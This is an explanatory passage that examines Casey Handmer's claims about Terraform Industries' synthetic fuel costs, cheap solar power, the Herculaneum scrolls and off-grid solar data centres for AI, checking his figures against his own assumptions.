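He also wrote that nearly 3,000 panels were in place by the end of March. That date looks wrong, because Core Memory's reporter watched a machine driving the array's posts into the ground in late April, and Weickert has a photograph of the construction from May.

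Terraform's carbon dioxide figure is the most striking. Core Memory puts the cost at Climeworks, the best-known direct air capture company, at about $8 for the carbon dioxide from a gallon of petrol, or roughly $900 a tonne. However, Terraform's figure is an internal estimate, and its test consisted of heating limestone until more than 85% of it had broken down. The test is good evidence that the calciner works, but little evidence of how long the flakes last over repeated cycles.

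Each team ran its own "smoke test", and Handmer planned the full deployment for later in 2026. The whole chain had run in the small 2024 demonstrator, but not yet at full scale on desert sunlight. In the company's posts since then, Weickert (27 October) and James (4 November) describe how their teams built the array and the capture system.

### What would the gas cost?

Americans price gas by the million BTU, the heat from about 19 kg of methane. Making that much takes about 9.6 kg of hydrogen and 52 kg of carbon dioxide. At the upper limits that Terraform reported, the ingredients cost

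`9.6 × $2 + 0.052 × $200 = $29.60`

before any spending on the reactor. The true figure may be lower, since Handmer gave ceilings and not exact costs. American gas sold for about $3 in April 2026, and Japanese and European gas costs around $10 when no war is disturbing the market, according to ckalitin (2026), in *What Commodity Prices Are Required For Terraform Industries To Be Competitive?*. With the company's targets of $1 for hydrogen and $100 for carbon dioxide, the sum falls to $14.80, or about $16 after ckalitin's allowance for losses. Terraform could hit both targets and still be five times too expensive for the American market.

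The cost of electricity alone would make the gas uncompetitive there. By pkkim's figures, a million BTU takes about 865 kWh, which costs $14 at 1.6 cents per kWh. Even if every machine were free, power would have to fall to about a third of a cent per kWh before the gas could sell for $3.

Methanol is a better product for Terraform because competitors also have to make it, usually from natural gas, instead of pumping it out of the ground. A tonne of methanol takes about 1.37 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 0.19 tonnes of hydrogen. At the company's targets, ckalitin calculates a cost of $342 a tonne, against a normal market price of about $400. That leaves $58 for profit and anything else the calculation omits. At the cost ceilings reported from Muroc, the ingredients come to about $650, so methanol isn't profitable yet either.

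An American tax credit of $3 per kilogram of clean hydrogen would greatly improve these figures for a plant's first ten years. One Terraformer would earn about $77,000 a year from the credit and $8,100 from its gas, by pkkim's estimate. But Handmer's rule for founders, as TBPN Digest summarises it, is that nobody can fight capitalism at massive scale, and a business that depended on the credit would be doing that.

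### Is power at Muroc really 1.6 cents?

The answer depends on what money costs. Suppose each watt of panels yields 2.2 kWh a year, which is full power for a quarter of the time. Then

`2.2 × $0.016 = $0.035 a year;  $0.035 / $0.70 = 5%`

At 1.6 cents the array earns back a twentieth of its cost each year, so it takes 20 years to break even with no interest and no upkeep. An owner who borrowed at 7% over 30 years would have to pay back 8.06% of the cost annually:

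`$0.70 × 0.0806 / 2.2 = $0.026 per kWh`

ckalitin also arrived at 1.6 cents for 2026, explicitly with an interest rate of zero, on the grounds that Terraform can own its array and need not finance it like an ordinary solar farm. That avoids a bank loan, but Terraform's investors presumably want a return as well.

The difference in power price also affects the cost of hydrogen. Handmer estimates that the materials for an electrolyser stack cost well below $100 per kilowatt. With a stack cost of $100 per kilowatt, a five-year payback, 79 kWh per kilogram of hydrogen and power at 1.6 cents per kWh, the earlier formula gives $1.98 per kilogram, just within his claim of under $2. With power at 2.6 cents, it gives about $2.75. At the higher power price, Handmer's case for a cheap, inefficient electrolyser also depends on efficient ones staying expensive.

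The array is still impressive. It cost $0.70 per watt at a small first site in California, while pkkim puts the low end for large American solar farms at $1.10–1.25. The comparison favors Muroc because it has no inverters or grid connection to pay for, but a Terraformer doesn't need them.

### Can solar fall far enough?

Handmer's main reply to critics who object to the cost is that solar power will keep getting cheaper, and he expects to break even with fossil fuel by 2030 at the latest. The company's white paper, which pkkim quotes, assumes that costs fall 30% each time solar production doubles, and that production doubles about every three years.

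An array would have to cost about $0.10 per watt, a seventh of the price at Muroc, to make power for a third of a cent at 7% interest. That takes five or six doublings, or until the early 2040s. Matching imported gas at $10 requires arrays at about $0.32 per watt, which takes until around 2033. Both dates assume that the rest of the Terraformer is free, so 2030 looks too early for pipeline gas on the company's own assumptions. That date is more plausible for methanol, or for places where gas is unusually expensive.

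The dates also depend on the whole array getting cheaper as fast as the panels do. Halen Mattison, whose start-up General Galactic recently turned away from synthetic fuels, told Core Memory that the obstacle was labour, permits and land, not the panels or the fuel-making system. Terraform kept all three under control at Muroc, which partly answers him, but it has done so only once. Even ckalitin, who hopes to work for Handmer for decades, forecasts that power costs will level off at about 0.8 cents in 2036, before interest. At that price, the electricity to make a million BTU of fuel would still cost $7.

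Handmer also thinks countries should want fuel they can make at home, because cheap drones make it easy to attack oil and gas facilities. In 2026 the conflict with Iran shut Qatar's gas export terminal and sent prices soaring, and he estimates that fighting has knocked out about 10% of the world's capacity to produce and deliver oil in five years. Some countries may well pay extra for homemade fuel, but selling it at a premium is different from beating fossil fuel on price.

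Rebecca Dell of the climate non-profit ClimateWorks called synthetic natural gas "a terrible idea, full stop". Burning it puts the captured carbon back into the air. Handmer accepts that the fuel would not undo past emissions, but it would stop new carbon coming out of the ground. He also thinks ships and aircraft will need liquid fuel for the foreseeable future, because it holds about ten times as much usable energy as a battery of the same weight. This argument supports making methanol and jet fuel more than it supports making gas to heat houses.

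### Other ways to make the fuel

Handmer keeps a spreadsheet of competitors, and told his staff in November 2025 that half of them were defunct or nearly so. Prometheus, an American rival, said in July 2025 that its Titan Forge Alpha plant was already making methanol from air and solar power, and that customers had pre-ordered more than 11 million tons of fuel. The plant's reactor turns carbon dioxide directly into fuel, without a separate step to make hydrogen. If the plant works as described, Prometheus made methanol from air off-grid a year before Muroc.

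Syntholene plans to make jet fuel in Iceland with geothermal energy, but its plant has so far produced only hydrogen, according to Amir (2026) in *Oil wells that never run dry*. Circularity Fuels is developing a compact reactor for synthetic gas and is still doing small-scale research. The Department of Energy's *CX-035131* (2026) records federal funding for that research.

The Liaoyuan project in China has received the world's largest reactor for making methanol from renewable hydrogen and captured carbon dioxide, and aims to produce 170,000 tonnes a year, reports Brown (2026) in *e-methanol reactor powers major renewable methanol project in China*. Based on pkkim's energy figures, Terraform would need roughly 1,400 one-megawatt machines to match that output.

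## What has he argued on his blog and in interviews about solar power and AI?

Cheap solar power, on which Terraform's business depends, is also a main theme of Handmer's public writing. His blog, caseyhandmer.wordpress.com, covers many other subjects too. The Space Business Podcast devoted an episode to his posts on space, which include one on misconceptions about Starship and another on how to terraform Mars. He often tests an idea by multiplying a few physical quantities to see whether the result rules it out.

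He used this method when McKenzie asked him in 2024 how cheap solar could get. Handmer imagined an ideal panel made of a plastic sheet about a tenth of a millimetre thick, coated with 20 microns of silicon. The silicon would weigh about 47 grams per square metre. If each square metre produces 250 watts in full sun, a gigawatt of panels needs less than 200 tonnes of silicon. Handmer expects to see solar installed for a cent per watt in his lifetime.

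The calculation shows that materials need not stop panels from getting cheaper, but panels are only part of the cost. In 2025 Handmer put their price at 8 cents a watt without tariffs, about a ninth of the 70 cents a watt Terraform paid for its finished array at Muroc. He also said panel prices fall 43% each time cumulative production doubles. At that rate, four doublings would bring almost the tenfold drop in solar costs he predicted on Cheeky Pint, if the cost of the rest of the array fell as quickly.

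### Ink in a burnt scroll

Handmer also wrote a post about the Herculaneum scrolls, a library of papyrus that the eruption of Vesuvius buried and carbonised in AD 79. The scrolls crumble when unrolled. In 2019 Brent Seales of the University of Kentucky used a particle accelerator to make three-dimensional X-ray scans of some of them, with a resolution as fine as 4 microns. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who had also backed Terraform, launched a contest in March 2023 to read the scrolls from the scans. Seales's student Stephen Parsons had already trained software to detect ink on loose fragments, where he could check the results against visible writing, but nobody had yet found ink inside a closed scroll.

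Handmer spent hours staring at images of papyrus that other contributors had digitally flattened. He noticed a cracked texture in places, and in early August 2023 he published this "crackle pattern" on his blog. One patch looked like the Greek letter pi, or the bottom of a capital eta. Vesuvius Challenge's *First word discovered in unopened Herculaneum scroll by 21yo computer science student* (2023) credits him as the first person to find ink in an unopened scroll, and the organisers gave him a $10,000 prize.

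Luke Farritor, the student in the title, trained a model on the crackle, used its output to find more examples, and trained it again. Eventually it revealed the word *porphyras*, "purple", which won him $40,000. Youssef Nader found the same word more clearly with models first developed for the loose fragments, without searching for crackle by eye. Nader knew from Farritor's results where to look, but a different technique producing the same letters is good evidence that the crackle was ink. The organisers have since awarded the contest's $700,000 Grand Prize.

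### Why speed matters more than the price of power

Handmer took up the question of how to power AI in March 2024, in a post called *How to Feed the AIs*. American utilities were forecasting the first big growth in electricity demand in decades, nearly all of it from data centres, and the grid had little spare capacity for them. He proposed building data centres off the grid, each with its own solar panels and batteries. In August 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him, in *China is killing the US on energy*, why the companies paying for data centres were choosing natural gas instead.

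Handmer's answer begins with how little electricity costs compared with chips. A large AI data centre costs about $50 for each watt it draws. Suppose the equipment lasts five years and power costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Then each kilowatt of computing costs

`equipment: $50,000 / 5 = $10,000 a year`

`electricity: 8,760 hours × $0.05 = $438 a year`

Doubling the price of power would add about 4% to the total, while waiting a year for a grid connection would delay all the revenue. So Handmer has good reason to say that these companies care about getting power quickly and hardly at all about its price.

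His own illustration is weaker. He imagines a customer who pays $100 a month for an AI service and uses about 10 cents' worth of electricity, so a hundredfold rise in the power price would add only about $10 to the bill. That assumes the customer uses roughly a million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) each month. For someone whose AI agents use 50 million tokens a month, the same rise would add nearly $500.

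### Are there enough gas turbines?

A company in a hurry can often tap a gas pipeline and rent turbines that arrive by truck, as xAI did for its Colossus data centre in Memphis. Handmer accepts that this made sense there, but says manufacturers have already sold almost all the turbines they will make before about 2030. A new turbine factory would take three to five years to increase output, and would then have to stay in steady production for 20 years to recover its cost. He doubts that a bank would finance one when solar and batteries may undercut gas long before the loan is repaid.

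Demand may also fall short. In 2025 northern Virginia had contracts for new data centres that would draw 40 GW, about eight times the load of those already running there, and companies may never build everything they have reserved.

Patel pointed out that makers of the fast memory used in AI chips had given similar reasons for not expanding, and then expanded anyway. Handmer agreed, and said that a supplier who refuses is really asking for money. But that undermines his case against gas, because if AI companies will pay almost anything for power, they can pay turbine makers in advance so that the bank doesn't bear the risk. The turbine shortage gives solar a few years' advantage, but it doesn't show that gas will lose in the long run.

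Handmer nevertheless predicted that by 2027 most data centres breaking ground would run mainly on solar power. Patel replied that companies would already be planning those sites. Handmer said that was why nearly every big name in the field had asked for his advice, often about projects of around 5 GW.

### Batteries instead of power lines

Handmer also expects batteries to take over much of the grid's work. Power lines move electricity from places where it is cheap to places where it is expensive, and batteries move it from cheap times of day to expensive ones, charging at noon and discharging at dusk. He reckons a battery earns money on about 300 days a year, while the most expensive lines carry their full load only in rare emergencies. As customers install batteries, those lines earn less, even as ageing equipment and wildfires make them more expensive to maintain. He expects electricity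 to travel much shorter distances in future, though he says every forecaster he respects disagrees with him.

The argument is strongest for the daily cycle and weakest for the seasons. Wingolog's *soot, solar, sedimentation, sin, & 'centers* describes a house in a foggy French valley with 9.5 kW of panels. In December the panels produced 145 kWh, while the house used 1,250. In the first half of May they produced more than twice what the house needed. No affordable battery can store electricity from May to December, so the house still depends on the grid in winter.

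Handmer told Patel that Europe's seasons were "not a big deal", because builders could put up extra panels. But the panels on one French roof ran at 2% of their rated output in December, so a data centre there would need about 49 watts of panels for every watt it used. Handmer does suggest starting in Spain, which is a much better site.

### Ten acres per megawatt

For his preferred location, the emptier parts of Texas, Handmer works out what a one-megawatt rack of chips would need. Panels there average about 25% of their rated output, so the rack needs 4 MW of panels in steady weather. To keep it running 99.99% of the time, through runs of dark days, he multiplies that by 2.5:

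`(1 MW / 0.25) × 2.5 = 10 MW of panels`

He allows one acre for each megawatt of panels, so the rack needs ten acres. It also needs 24 hours of storage, which takes six of Tesla's truck-sized batteries. A one-gigawatt data centre would therefore need 10,000 acres, or about 40 square kilometres, and 6,000 batteries.

The acre per megawatt is his most optimistic assumption. An acre is 4,047 square metres, and panels that turn 25% of full sunlight into electricity would have to cover all of it, with no gaps for access, to produce a megawatt. In 2024 Handmer told McKenzie that a megawatt of panels took about five acres, and that two or three would be enough within a few years. At three acres per megawatt, the one-gigawatt site would need 30,000 acres, compared with the 20,000 given in *How to Feed the AIs*. At five, it would need 50,000 acres, a square about 14 km on a side.

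Even at the largest figure, land would cost little compared with the data centre itself. Handmer expects 50,000 acres in Texas to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while a gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion. The difficulty is finding that much land in one area and getting permission to build on it. He says the plots need not touch, since cables can join them, and that a site needs only an optical fibre to connect it to the outside world.

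The panels cost more than he suggested. In his 2024 post, he put solar power and batteries together at under $4 per watt of computing, less than a tenth of the cost of the data centre. But ten watts of panels at Muroc's price cost $7, before any batteries. The $4 figure makes more sense given what he told McKenzie that year, that American solar cost $0.20–0.30 a watt to install. Terraform's own array, which the company calls the cheapest in North America, cost more than twice that. Adding $7 to $50 is still affordable for a company that is desperate for power, but it is a good reason to look for ways to use fewer panels.

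### A little gas saves a lot of panels

One way is to keep a generator for the worst days. Most of Handmer's extra panels are there for a few dark winter days and sit largely unused the rest of the year. Patel cited a calculation by the energy blogger Austin Vernon that a data centre needs 60% fewer panels if generators supply about a tenth of its power in winter. The same reduction would shrink Handmer's layout from ten acres per megawatt to four and, at Muroc's price, save about $4.2 billion on panels for a one-gigawatt site.

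A study involving the power developer Scale Microgrids also favoured about 90% solar and 10% gas. Handmer says he was a minority voice on it, arguing for 100% solar. He accepts that designers can trade panels, batteries and generators against one another, and that a wide range of mixtures costs nearly the same. The turbine shortage he cites is also a weaker objection to the mixed design than to an all-gas plant, because diesel engines can provide the backup.

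He sees the surplus as a benefit. An array built to power a data centre through the darkest week produces more than the data centre needs on almost every other day, and its operator could sell the excess to a nearby town very cheaply. But the town would still need another supply during the darkest week, and the power line to it would require some of the negotiations that going off-grid was meant to avoid.

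Going off-grid simplifies the wiring because batteries and chips, like Terraform's electrolysers, work on direct current. Handmer would again leave out the transformers and match the voltages with simple converters. He and Matt Weickert discussed this again in January 2026 in *Direct Current Data Centers*, on Terraform's blog. The chipmaker Nvidia is also working on supplying its equipment with direct current, at 800 volts, so this part of his plan does not depend on solar prevailing over other power sources.

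### Permits

Handmer thinks permits slow American solar more than money or technology does. He complains that installing panels on empty private land can trigger a four-year review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the effects of projects they approve. In southern California, he says, officials may treat an off-grid array like a chemical plant. He described paying a biologist $10,000 because of a tuft of grass that a bee might sometimes eat. The bee was not endangered, and the grass was on industrial land between a rocket test stand and a chemical plant.

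He wants an exemption for solar and offers to set money aside in advance to remove the panels after 20 years. He also argues that panels may help a desert by shading the soil and keeping it moist. That may be true in some places, but it would not establish what happens to the animals and plants on 50,000 acres, and reviews are meant to answer questions of that kind.

Terraform's own experience partly contradicts him. Weickert's work on Muroc, from the search for land to the finished site, took about a year, so a determined team can evidently get a small array approved in California in well under four years. A site several thousand times larger would face more opposition, but Handmer would put it in Texas, which he says is building solar ten times as fast as California.

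### China and the United States

Patel worried most that China would win an AI race decided by energy, because by his figures it makes about 20 times as many solar panels a year as the United States. Handmer thinks chips will stay scarcer than panels. He judged in 2025 that China could not yet make advanced chips, and that American solar manufacturing was only about five years behind China's. He said the United States could build a complete panel industry in two years or less if it had unlimited money. Patel objected that many of Handmer's forecasts assume the urgency of the Second World War, so they describe what a country could do more than what it is likely to do.

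Handmer is more convincing on tariffs. A 200% tariff on 8-cent panels adds 16 cents a watt. With ten watts of panels for each watt of computing, the tariff adds $1.60 per watt of computing, or about 3% of the data centre's cost. He had told McKenzie that if China wanted to sell panels below cost, the United States should buy as many as it could and stockpile them.

He admits that his company's technology would help China most. China has plenty of electricity but imports most of its oil by sea, along routes its navy could not easily defend. Synthetic fuel would remove that weakness. Terraform does not work with China and has no plans to, but he points out that the chemistry is a century old and that Chinese projects are already pursuing it.

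### How many minds to the acre?

Handmer sees artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, as the next in a series of technologies that overcome limits on the economy. Before the Industrial Revolution, the amount that people and horses could eat limited how much work an economy could do. AI would overcome the limit on thinking as engines overcame that limit on physical work. He expects competition between AI companies to push the price of machine thought down towards the cost of producing it, even as its value to the economy grows.

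Patel suggested that energy use might then be a better measure of an economy than GDP, which can miss the value of things that become very cheap. Handmer supported him with the example of oil, which costs about a hundredth as much as food for the same energy and is no less useful for being cheap. But energy use has a similar flaw. By Patel's figures, a leading AI chip does about as much computing as a brain but uses 50 times the power. If engineers closed that gap, chips could do 50 times as much computing with the same energy.

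Handmer has given very different estimates of how much thinking an acre could support. In 2024 he equated a human brain with 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site with a million chips on 20,000 acres would match 1,000 people, or one for every 20 acres. In the 2025 conversation Patel equated a brain with a single H100, and Handmer's calculations implied the same. Handmer said that an acre could support a thousand people's worth of thought, but by his own figures a megawatt runs a thousand chips and takes ten acres, so the answer should be a hundred people per acre. With that correction, his estimate still rose 2,000-fold in 17 months, almost entirely because the number of chips assumed to match a brain fell from 1,000 to one.

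The 2024 post considers using all the sunlight Earth receives, about 173,000 terawatts, to power AI. If panels converted it without loss, it would run 247 trillion H100s at 700 watts each, which he reckons is equivalent to about 150 billion people. Chips as efficient as brains could support the equivalent of about 5 quadrillion people.

Handmer asked whether AI would turn out to be a solar panel maximiser, a play on the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. He warned, half joking, that people might try to cover the world in solar panels. A solar data centre would be worth about $3 million an acre, so its builder could spend 3% of the budget on land and still outbid almost any farmer. He wrote that paving the world, oceans included, would take about 20 years, and that people should probably think about how they want it to go.

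The date is too early even on his own figures. Covering the planet would take about 128,000 terawatts of panels, and the world installed 0.46 terawatts in 2023. If installations double every two years, the fastest rate he gave Patel, covering the planet would take about 33 years. It would also require almost unlimited demand for computing, and enough chip factories to meet that demand.

In 2024 he found it hard to imagine that computing in space would ever be cheaper than on spare land. With Patel he speculated more freely about minds living on solar sails. Each sail would be a square metre of paper-thin silicon with a processor in the middle, and would steer by sunlight and communicate by laser. He called this "the future human form" and said it needed only a little more progress in software. But it would also need a much larger sail. Near Earth, a square metre of 25% efficient panel produces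 about 340 watts, a third of what Patel allows for one H100. If a brain takes 1,000 chips, as Handmer wrote in 2024, the sail would have to cover about 2,000 square metres.

In October 2026 he dated Terraform Industries' update "T+11 months since the Singularity", as if it had already happened. The word usually means the point at which AI starts to advance too fast for anyone to predict what follows. He did not explain the phrase there, but eleven months earlier was November 2025. *November Inflection* (2026) describes that month, when Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.5, as a turning point in AI programming. Handmer may well have meant the same thing, with some exaggeration for effect.

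Handmer does not discuss alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, in either *How to Feed the AIs* or the Patel interview. The regulations he argues about there govern solar panels. He told Patel that Terraform would eventually go to Mars and "help our robot overlords make more of themselves out of dirt".
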